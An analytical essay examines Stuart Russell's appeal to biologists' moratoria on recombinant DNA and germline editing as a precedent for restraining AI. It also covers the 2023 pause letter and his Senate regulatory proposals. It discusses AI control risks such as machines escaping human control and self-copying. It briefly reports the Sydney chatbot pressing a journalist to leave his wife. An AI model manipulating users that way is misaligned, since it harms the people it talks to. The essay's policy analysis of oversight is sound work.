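# Stuart Russell on biologists' moratoria as a precedent for restraint in AI

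## What does Russell say the biologists' example shows?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), a standard textbook in the field. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to the Center's *Stuart Russell* (2021). In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he argues that AI researchers have been following a bad plan for building machines and should change it before the machines become more capable than people.

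Russell considers the objection that nobody can control research, so there is little point in raising concerns about where it leads. Part of his answer comes from biology. In the 1970s biologists agreed to a moratorium, or temporary halt, on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists have also largely held back from germline alteration, a change to the human genome that later generations inherit. Russell thinks this history shows that scientists can give up promising work, but he is much less sure that it shows they could do so in AI. He calls the lesson "mixed" (page 156).

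Russell's answer depends on two problems that he sets out in chapter 5. The gorilla problem (page 132) is whether humans can keep control in a world with machines more intelligent than they are. It is named after gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human line and whose survival now depends on what humans will allow. The King Midas problem (page 137) is the danger of giving a machine an objective that does not match what people want. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. In Russell's modern version, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumors so that it can run more trials at once.

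Not building smarter machines is the obvious remedy if the problem is simply that they would exist, but if the problem is that their objectives are wrong, engineers can try to build them differently. Russell prefers to redesign them, and this affects how much he tries to show with the biologists' example.

### The argument on pages 154 to 156

In chapter 6 Russell goes through the reasons people give for ignoring the risk from AI. Some people accept that the risk is real but still see no reason to act, and the first of their arguments he discusses is "You can't control research." When someone suggests that advanced AI might be dangerous, they reply that banning AI research is impossible.

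Russell first objects that nobody had asked for a ban. He grants that the answer might be appropriate if the gorilla problem were the only concern, since preventing the creation of superintelligent AI would require some constraint on research. But he says recent discussion has centered on the King Midas problem, and the people who raise it generally want more attention to badly designed systems, without cutting research. An engineer who worries about containment failures at nuclear plants is not trying to ban nuclear physics. On his account, solving the King Midas problem would also solve the gorilla problem, because the machines would never come into conflict with humans.

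That reply does not rely on the biologists' example, but it works only if somebody finds the better design in time. In Russell and Woodson (2020), an interview for the Carnegie Council's podcast, Russell described his own proposal for machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore ask permission and accept being switched off. He said he did not know whether it was the final solution. So it still matters whether people could hold research back if they had to.

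Russell calls the biologists' example "a very interesting historical precedent for cutting off research" (page 155). In his account, biologists in the early 1970s began to worry that recombinant DNA methods might endanger human health and the global ecosystem. Two meetings at Asilomar in California, in 1973 and 1975, led first to a moratorium and then to detailed safety guidelines that matched precautions to the risk of each experiment. Some experiments, such as those with toxin genes, remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which helped write the NIH's guidelines. Since 2000 those guidelines have barred funding approval for any protocol involving germline alteration, and over fifty countries followed with legal prohibitions.

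Russell writes that CRISPR-Cas9, a precise method of editing genomes, revived the old dream of "improving the human stock". An international summit in 2015 called for restraint until society had reached a broad consensus. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui reported editing three embryos, and at least two babies were born as a result. An international outcry followed, and in March 2019 a group of leading scientists called for a formal moratorium.

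Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Germline alteration is an area of research with huge potential.
2. Scientists, funders and governments have nonetheless agreed to hold back from it.
3. The restraint has held almost completely, and the work has not gone underground or moved to countries without rules.
4. So people can refrain from an area of research with huge potential.
5. But germline alteration has features that general-purpose AI lacks, and nobody has yet proposed a plausible form for a regulation that would curtail AI research.
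6. So the example does not establish that people could restrain AI in the same way.

Russell asserts that a field can refrain from promising research, but he doubts that people can restrain AI in the same way. The first claim is enough to refute the slogan at the head of his section, "you can't control research," because the slogan is general and one good counterexample disproves it. The claim does much less against the answer he attributes to his opponents, which is about AI research in particular. He had already largely agreed with them on that narrower point, writing on page 136 that a ban on general-purpose AI is unlikely to be enforceable or effective, and that if ending progress in AI is the only way to solve the gorilla problem, "it isn't going to be solved."

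The evidence for the weak claim is also thinner than Russell's confident tone suggests. His three notes to the passage (page 312) all cite statements by scientists: the summary of the 1975 conference by Paul Berg and colleagues, the statement from the 2015 summit, and the 2019 call for a moratorium. These documents show what scientists asked for but not whether everyone complied, and Russell cites nothing for his claim that the work did not go underground. Russell presumably writes "almost completely successful" rather than "completely" because of He Jiankui's experiment.

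### Four differences between germline alteration and AI

Russell names four features of germline alteration and says they do not apply to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can take on the whole range of tasks that people can. He makes this comparison in three sentences, without explaining how AI differs. He gives most of that explanation on pages 135 and 136, where he discusses why general-purpose AI is hard to ban.

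A regulator can define germline alteration and recognize it when someone does it. But progress in general-purpose AI, as Russell described it in 2019, happens mainly on whiteboards, where researchers pose and solve mathematical problems, and nobody knows in advance which ideas and equations to forbid.

It is also only one use of genetics, so a country can prohibit it and leave the rest of the field alone. Russell thinks AI research can't be separated so neatly. Researchers who make progress on general-purpose AI are often working on something else, such as game playing, medical diagnosis or travel planning, and their techniques turn out to apply widely. A ban could not spare those applications without missing much of the research that advances general-purpose AI.

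The biologists' research also needs specialized equipment and human beings to experiment on, while AI research at a whiteboard needs neither. Russell's view of the equipment seems to have shifted later. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, reproduced by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*, he suggested that computers should refuse to run any program without proof that it is safe. He thought bad actors would struggle to get around such a check because developing their own hardware would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. This proposal was about running software, not banning research, but it only makes sense if dangerous AI needs specialized equipment.

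Finally, germline alteration falls within reproductive medicine, which regulators already watched closely, so anyone who wanted to forbid it could add a rule to an existing system. AI had no such system in 2019, and in 2023 Russell was still telling the senators that the United States would need an agency for it.

These differences count against the comparison only if they helped the restraint in biology succeed, which Russell does not argue. It is easy to believe that identifiability helped, since nobody can enforce a rule against an act they cannot recognize. The other features may have mattered less than, say, the memory of eugenics, which Russell mentions but does not include in his explanation.

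The four features also describe only the germline half of his example. Recombinant DNA is a general method with many uses, and most experiments with it involve no human subjects. In those respects it looks more like AI than germline alteration does. But by Russell's own account, the moratorium on recombinant DNA gave way to guidelines, and most of the work went ahead. He claims near-complete success only for germline alteration.

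The four features belong to the technologies, but his closing remark, that no one had "come up with any plausible form" for a regulation to curtail AI research, describes the proposals that existed in 2019. A good proposal would overturn it. Russell later supported one attempt at restraint by signing the March 2023 open letter, which called for laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. Even then, Sharma (2025) reports, he rejected the reading that the letter would ban AI research.

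### Where Russell leaves the example out

Russell did not use the example in several later settings where it would have fit. In October 2019 he turned his replies to the skeptics into an article for IEEE Spectrum, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He kept the arguments about switching machines off, overpopulation on Mars and Luddism, but dropped the passage on controlling research. The cut may mean little, since an article has less room than a chapter.

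In the 2020 interview, Woodson asked Russell how society would govern self-driving cars. Russell answered with the history of ordinary cars, which became safer over decades through better brakes, better training and speed laws. He wanted to keep autonomous weapons "as a separate concern" from the loss of control over intelligent machines, because such weapons could kill enormous numbers of people without being especially clever. He talked about open letters, a possible treaty and public pressure on governments.

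Biologists' opposition to biological weapons would be the natural comparison for that campaign, and it is a different precedent from the research moratoria. Scientists who refuse to make weapons give up one use of their knowledge but can continue their research, whereas a moratorium stops the research itself.

At the 2023 hearing Russell used examples from other industries. He told the senators that designers of nuclear plants once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since risen to once in 10 million years. He also mentioned aircraft autopilots and the auditing of company accounts. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was the only witness to bring up biology as a model. He wanted universities to have ethics review boards for AI like those in biology and medicine. Russell said he agreed with the other witnesses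 and went on to discuss legal liability, using the comparison of a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets. In all these cases an activity continues under rules, which suits someone who cares more about making AI safe than about stopping it.

### Berg's warning about timing

The biologists appear once more in the book, on page 182, where their example is less hopeful. Russell has just described the race to sell self-driving cars, in which the first company to succeed gains a large, self-reinforcing advantage and companies become less cautious. He then quotes a 2008 retrospective by the biologist Paul Berg, who co-organized the 1975 Asilomar conference. Berg advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work with the wider public, as early as possible, on how to regulate a new technology. He wrote that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate the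 research.

Russell does not say whether AI had already passed that point, but his own figures suggest that it had, or nearly had. He valued human-level AI at thousands of trillions of dollars (page 136) and expected enormous momentum from corporations and governments as a result. At the Senate hearing he said that start-ups pursuing human-level AI were receiving roughly $10 billion a month, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation, and that no government agency could match it. In biology, by contrast, Russell notes that the NIH funds virtually all basic medical research in the United States (page 155). This meant that it could attach conditions to most of the work. He does not list funding among the differences between germline alteration and AI, though it looks at least as important as the ones he does list.

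He also did not conclude from Berg that governments should regulate AI early. He writes on page 183 that the most important thing AI researchers can do is to design provably safe and beneficial systems, and that "only then" will it make sense to attempt general regulation. By 2023 he wanted regulation to come first. He still expected provably safe designs, which governments could then make mandatory, but he told the senators that "until then, we need real regulation."

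Russell's two passages are also inconsistent about what happened at Asilomar. On page 155, he writes that the meetings led to a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments and then to guidelines, and that the bar on germline alteration came only with the NIH rules in force since 2000. On page 182, he describes the 1975 conference as the one "that led to a moratorium on genetic modification of humans". In a case study of the conference, Katja Grace writes that a group made up mostly of scientists met and designed safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research. Her account is close to the guidelines on page 155 but far from page 182, where Russell presents a meeting about how to continue experiments as one that stopped a different kind of work.

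## What did the biologists do, and did their restraint hold?

Neither of Russell's versions of Asilomar is quite right. The moratorium on recombinant DNA began seven months before the 1975 conference, and the conference ended it. Germline alteration was not on the agenda. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, by the historian Yi (2025), reports that David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. In the introduction, Yi makes a slip like Russell's, crediting the 1975 participants with calling for the pause.

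### The experiment Berg's laboratory gave up

In December 1970 a graduate student, Janet Mertz, joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford to work on SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors. She planned to join the virus's genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and put the result into *E. coli*. The bacteria would then copy the viral genes for her to study. She described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in 1971. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that an escaped strain could spread a cancer gene through the population, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. He contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop.

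Berg saw no real danger at first. Mertz dropped the project anyway, partly because genetic engineering in general made her uneasy, and Berg suspended the work that winter. By June 1972 Mertz had found a much easier way to make the hybrid molecules. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put them into bacteria, she answered that she had sterilized them instead. (The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* has it that Berg never planned to put the hybrids into bacteria. Mertz certainly did, on Yi's account, and told her class so.)

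Berg then organized the first Asilomar meeting, in January 1973, on the hazards of working with tumor viruses. Russell counts it among the meetings that led to the moratorium, but the immediate push came from a Gordon Research Conference on nucleic acids in June 1973. There, Herbert Boyer announced that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two drug-resistance plasmids and grown the product in *E. coli*. The simplicity of the method worried people, and those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Berg.

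### What the Berg letter asked for

The committee published its letter on 26 July 1974. Eleven scientists signed, Boyer and Cohen among them. In Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

1. Making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that those strains did not already have. This type also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
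2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as plasmids or the DNA of other viruses.

They asked only that researchers think carefully before starting a further group of experiments, which joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. Other work could go on. The National Library of Medicine's description of the letter as requesting a moratorium on recombinant DNA research therefore makes the request sound much broader than it was.

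The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. They also asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee, which became the RAC, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Grace and the National Library of Medicine both report that scientists observed the moratorium universally. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light, but that is still impressive for a voluntary request that many scientists disliked. It helped that the request was modest, and Grace notes that the committee kept its list short partly to make acceptance more likely. Commercialization continued during the moratorium, with Stanford applying for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's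 methods in November 1974.

### From the moratorium to the NIH guidelines

The Asilomar conference opened on 24 February 1975 and ran for three and a half days, so the pause lasted about seven months. About 150 scientists attended, and most agreed that the work should resume under safeguards. But James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, voted against the organizers' document, as did Cohen and Joshua Lederberg.

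To match precautions to risk, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes |
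| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria and plasmids | Putting animal-virus or mammalian DNA into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air | Extending drug resistance in the more virulent human pathogens |

The conference's most original idea was to use weakened bacteria, with strains and plasmids that could barely multiply outside a laboratory, so that an escaped organism would probably die. With that precaution, experiments joining animal viruses to plasmids moved from the deferred list to the moderate level, and something close to Mertz's abandoned project was now allowed.

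Russell is right that a few experiments stayed off limits. Berg and colleagues asked researchers not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten liters of any culture that could make harmful products.

Russell is slightly wrong about the RAC, which he says the NIH set up after the conference. The NIH official Talbot (1983) records in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the committee first met the day after Asilomar, so it already existed. It spent more than a year turning the conference's provisional advice into detailed rules, which the NIH issued on 23 June 1976.

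Those rules gave every permitted experiment two ratings. The first, from P1 to P4, described the laboratory. P1 meant ordinary good practice, while at P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The second, from EK1 to EK3, described how well the bacteria and plasmids would contain the DNA if they escaped. At EK2, no more than about one in 100 million could survive outside special laboratory conditions, and EK3 also required tests in animals. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six classes of experiment that the rules prohibited for the time being. These covered the Asilomar exclusions and added others, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment and any transfer of drug resistance that could make a treatment less effective.

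The rules did not stay strict for long. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some entirely. It then revised the rules about every three months, mostly to loosen them further. Talbot reports that by 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. Grace found that few constraints remained by 2015.

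### Why scientists complied

The NIH did not enforce the seven-month moratorium, though its control over research funding clearly mattered once there were guidelines. The small size of the field and the standing of the signatories better explain why scientists observed the moratorium. The signatories included many of the field's leading figures, so a scientist who ignored the letter would have been defying people whose good opinion mattered. Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, thinks the field's small size made a voluntary consensus easier to reach.

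The biologists also acted partly out of fear of outsiders. On the last night at Asilomar, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant DNA hurt someone. According to Grace, the talk frightened people into producing recommendations the next day. Many also hoped to keep legislators away by regulating themselves.

That threat was real. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board whose members, including a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with some additions. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, but none reached the floor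 of either chamber. The National Library of Medicine claims that no federal, state or local proposal became law, but Talbot lists several towns, as well as New York State and Maryland, that did legislate.

Without a federal law, private companies never had to follow the guidelines. Grace found that they followed them anyway, and more carefully than most universities, which had less money to spend on safety.

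The clearest known breach happened at the University of California, San Francisco. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher there, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi attributes this to a misunderstanding about the approval process. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. A researcher who observed Boyer's laboratory in those years wrote that among young scientists racing to clone insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

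Boyer's company, Genentech, found a lawful way around the rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so the company had chemists build an artificial version, which was not subject to the same restrictions. By September 1978 its scientists had bacteria making insulin.

### Germline alteration

Restraint over the human germline has a separate history that began well before 2000, the date Russell gives. By 1985 the RAC had issued guidance for researchers who wanted to test gene therapy on patients. The committee would consider treatments that altered a patient's own body cells but, for the time being, not proposals to alter the germline. The NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) carried the same policy. The policy was weaker than a ban because the guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money.

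Several national bans also predate 2000. Germany made germline alteration a crime in 1990, and in 1997 the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine prohibited any intervention intended to change the genome of a person's descendants. Russell's order of events is still largely right if the RAC's policy is moved back to 1985, although he offers no evidence that other countries were following the American committee. His figure of more than fifty countries is, if anything, too low. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 96 countries had some policy on the subject. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. Some of the prohibitions were guidelines rather than statutes.

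The organizers of the 2015 summit in Washington set two conditions for germline editing in patients: researchers had to resolve the safety problems, and society had to reach the broad consensus that Russell mentions. They also said laboratory research on embryos should continue, as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy. Russell offers this history as a precedent for "cutting off research", but this part of it fits badly because the organizers wanted to hold back only one use of the research.

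He Jiankui ignored them and worked in secret until he announced his results in 2018. The two babies Russell mentions were twin girls, and another couple had a third edited child the following year. Other scientists thought the experiment reckless, partly because CRISPR was so new, according to NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025). He Jiankui had hoped to protect the children against HIV, but there is no proof that it worked. A Chinese court convicted him in December 2019, two months after Russell's book came out. He served three years in prison for "illegal medical practices", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. In 2018 China had guidelines against such experiments but no criminal law specifically covering them. One took effect in March 2021.

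The call for a moratorium that Russell mentions came in March 2019, between the announcement and the trial. Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries signed it, including Paul Berg, 45 years after his first such letter. They proposed that governments forbid all clinical uses of germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself under agreed conditions. No international agreement followed. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still calling for enforceable international rules in a medical journal article, summarized in *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

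### Russell's claims in 2026

Russell wrote in 2019 that the consensus against germline alteration had been "almost completely successful". Judging by births, he still seems to be right. The three children born from embryos He Jiankui edited remain the only publicly known births from edited embryos. No country's law explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). South Africa had moved toward permitting it with a section in its 2024 research-ethics guidelines, but the national ethics council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected.

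It is harder to know how much of this is restraint. Researchers still cannot confirm that they have edited every relevant cell of an embryo correctly, because checking all the cells would destroy it. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious single-gene disorder can already have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. A doctor who declines to edit an embryo today therefore gives up very little, and the consensus has not yet been tested by a method that works.

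That may change soon. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes experiments with base editing, a newer technique that often performs better than earlier CRISPR methods and may make it possible to engineer embryos. By June 2025 a California company, Bootstrap Bio, was raising money for embryo editing, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). That August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a New York company, later called Manhattan Genomics, that meant to work openly toward gene-edited babies. It shut down in March 2026 over what Tie called "co-founder conflict" (Undark, 2026), and she started Origin Genomics the same month. By September, Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells and hoped to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh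 the risks, according to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

None of these companies has announced a pregnancy, but their plans depend on ending the agreement that Russell described in 2019.

Russell's second claim, that bans had not driven the work underground or into unregulated countries, was doubtful when he made it, because He Jiankui had worked in secret. Russell describes that case on the same pages. But it was only one experiment, and no underground industry has come to light since.

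As for unregulated countries, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that another American company, Preventive, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Origin Genomics promises to operate only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. Its founder has instead pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the rules, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The Center, which campaigns against heritable editing, calls this an "end-run" around federal prohibitions.

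The federal barrier to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo lapses unless Congress renews it each year. Since December 2015, a clause in the annual budget has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to do so. Some observers told NPR (2025) that the rules could change under the Trump administration, which favors deregulation and supports fertility treatment.

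In 1974 Berg's committee asked colleagues only to postpone a short list of experiments until a meeting the next year. Its main worry was that bacteria carrying foreign DNA might be dangerous, which scientists could investigate. Research continued under NIH rules, which the agency relaxed as evidence came in that the bacteria were not dangerous. The refusal to create edited children goes much further, since it has no end date and is backed by law in dozens of countries. Better experiments could satisfy the summit organizers' first condition, safety, but they cannot produce the broad agreement in society that was the second.

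## Why did Russell sign the 2023 pause letter?

Russell signed because he thought companies were developing AI faster than governments could regulate it, and he wanted to give governments time. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also consulted him, Yoshua Bengio and others while writing the letter, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Russell's name is second in the list of signatories, after Bengio's.

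### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

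Companies could continue other work, including selling their existing systems, which the signatories encouraged them to make safer and more accurate. The Institute said that only "a very small pool of actors" would have to stop anything. It admitted that "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague and suggested measuring the computation used in training instead.

The pause proposed in 2023 was close in scope and length to the one that followed the Berg letter, which covered a short list of experiments and lasted about seven months. But when Boyer and Cohen signed the Berg letter, they were calling for restraint in their own research. The list of prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute released in May 2023 includes three researchers from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

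### The appeal to cloning, the germline and Asilomar

Near the end of the letter, the signatories write that society has "hit pause" on other technologies that might have been catastrophic, and add, "We can do so here." A note gives four examples: human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly.

The letter cites the germline precedent without the reservations Russell attached to it in 2019. Most of its examples are also poor precedents for the six-month pause that the signatories wanted. The restraint on cloning and germline alteration has no end date, and eugenics was a social program more than a technology. Only gain-of-function research had a comparable pause, when the US government stopped funding some experiments in 2014 and allowed funding again in 2017.

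Recombinant DNA would have been a better choice, and the Institute added it nine days later in its FAQs. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for its request and argued that stepping back can build trust between scientists and the public and so speed up later progress. The Institute wrongly dated the halt in these experiments to the 1960s, before anyone could do them. Still, the biologists stopped briefly, wrote rules and started again, which is roughly what the signatories wanted from AI laboratories. The Institute notes that the FAQs do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so Russell might have put it differently.

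The letter also refers to a later Asilomar meeting, the Institute's three-day conference on beneficial AI in January 2017, where participants produced 23 guidelines called the Asilomar AI Principles. The pause letter's first paragraph quotes the Importance Principle, that advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and people should plan for it accordingly. In *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, Conn (2017) introduced this principle by comparing advanced AI with fire and agriculture. The signatories used the principle as a standard that the laboratories were failing to meet. Apart from its location, the 2017 conference had little in common with the biologists' moratorium, because its participants did not ask anyone to defer an experiment.

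### Russell's reasons

A few weeks after the letter, Russell explained why he had signed it in an interview that the World Economic Forum broadcast on its podcast in August 2023. He said people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research. He was concerned that companies had built a powerful technology and governments had not developed regulation for it. He wanted "a pause on the development and release of still more powerful models" while regulation caught up. This is slightly broader than the letter's request, which was only for a halt to training.

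Russell was stricter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for general-purpose AI. He said companies should not build it unless they already know how to keep control of it. He compared going ahead without that knowledge to generating nuclear power from uncontained explosions.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell had hoped that better design would make this kind of restraint unnecessary. But the companies instead trained large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word in human writing. Russell thought that a model trained to imitate people would probably pick up human goals too. His example was Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that kept urging a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife while he tried to talk about garden rakes.

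Russell thought language models were worse than the King Midas problem, in which somebody at least chose the objective. In his *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he wrote that "we don't even know what their objectives are." He saw no obvious way to fix this short of abandoning language models as a route to general-purpose AI, which he thought unlikely while investors were putting in billions of dollars a month. He does not say that this is why he came to support a pause, but it would explain his support, because a safer design is of little use if companies finish building the unsafe one first.

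Some critics had told Russell that the letter was a waste of time because it is impossible to regulate anything. Near the end of the podcast, he called this "simply not true" and mentioned aircraft and cars. He later returned to the biologists, adding genetic engineering as another area where "regulation was successful". He said that biologists in the 1970s decided against heritable changes to the human genome, and that their restrictions grew into a total ban on such changes and on human cloning, which "has pretty much held up to the present day."

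This is much less guarded than the book. Russell no longer lists any differences between biology and AI, and he again treats the laboratory rules of the 1970s and the later limits on the germline as one. In 2019 he used the example as evidence that people can cut off research, but by 2023 he was using it as evidence that they can regulate a technology. The second claim is far easier to support, and he had plenty of other examples of it.

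Russell repeated Berg's warning that regulation comes too late once commercial interests take over, though he said Berg's 2008 article had appeared in *Science* when it was in *Nature*. The host had asked whether governments had learned anything from twenty years of the internet, and Russell doubted it. He thought technology companies now had the kind of political power oil companies once had, and were using it to prevent regulation.

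If he was right, a voluntary pause was unlikely to succeed. Russell himself rejected a voluntary code of conduct for chatbots that give medical advice, because "there's money to be made" in ignoring it.

### When the six months ran out

The host pointed out that there had been no pause. Russell thought this was "up for debate". China had announced rules requiring AI systems to output true information, which no language model could reliably do, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company would not be training GPT-5. Neither led to a pause. The final Chinese rules, issued that July, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

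In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute marked the letter's six-month deadline with a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that companies were still "recklessly rushing to build more and more powerful systems". The Institute did find some progress, since more than 30,000 people had signed, the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, and Congress had held hearings. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had also signed, was less impressed and objected that "no new laws have passed".

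Russell was more positive about the letter's effect. He had long joked that an alien civilization had emailed humanity to announce its arrival and received an out-of-office reply. After the letter, he wrote, humanity had returned to the office and read the email. That fairly describes the attention the letter attracted, but he had wanted the pause so that regulation could catch up. After six months, regulation was further behind because the laboratories had kept going.

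### What Russell told the Senate

Russell set out his own proposals in the July testimony and in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he prepared for a Senate forum on AI risk that December. He does not mention the biologists in either.

In July he again disputed the claim that AI is impossible to regulate. He wrote that governments had done reasonably well with "nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, and sandwiches." Food safety experts had assured him that far more regulations apply to sandwiches than to AI. In each case the provider must show that a product meets safety criteria before selling or deploying it, and if the provider can't, "so be it". In December he made this requirement the center of his argument, with nuclear power, aviation and medicines as his examples.

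Regulators restrain these industries, whereas the biologists' moratorium relied on goodwill. An aircraft manufacturer can do all the research it likes, but it then has to satisfy a regulator with the power to refuse. Because the state enforces the rule, the manufacturer's agreement matters little. Regulation of this kind was also a convenient precedent for Russell, who kept having to deny that he wanted to ban research.

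Russell also cited CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Governments had agreed to phase them out, and he thought they could agree on AI too, since every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control.

The difficulty with all this is that aviation regulators know a good deal about what makes an aircraft safe. Russell admitted in July that nobody could write a criterion to prohibit "just those systems that present an existential risk", or identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. There was also no approved safe design for a regulator to require, as there is for nuclear plants. He proposed measures that governments could take anyway:

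| Proposal | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Licensing and registration | Providers would need a license, and would register their hardware, software and possibly their large training runs |
| Red lines | Systems must not copy themselves, break into other computers or defame real people, among other things |
| Removal from the market | A system that crossed a red line would have to come off the market at once, and its provider might pay a fine |
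| Checks in hardware | Computers would refuse software without an authorized producer's signature, and eventually without a proof of safety |

In 2019 Russell wrote that nobody had proposed a plausible form for a regulation to curtail AI research. These measures do not really answer that objection, because most of them restrict selling or running a system rather than researching one. Only registering training runs comes close to regulating research, and it would record the work without stopping it. Red lines avoid only part of the problem of definition he raised in 2019, since a regulator can recognize a program that copies itself without knowing which programs might one day threaten humanity. Russell called red lines "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, and he hoped they would force companies to learn how to control their systems.

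Safety tests before release do nothing about a dangerous system still in the laboratory, a gap the pause would have covered. Russell wrote in July that further development toward AGI, with safety and understanding at their current level, was likely to lead to unacceptable risk. In December he wrote that it "presents an unacceptable risk".

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 Russell signed another appeal from the Future of Life Institute. Hardin (2026) gives the text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable.

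Russell said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think could well cause human extinction.

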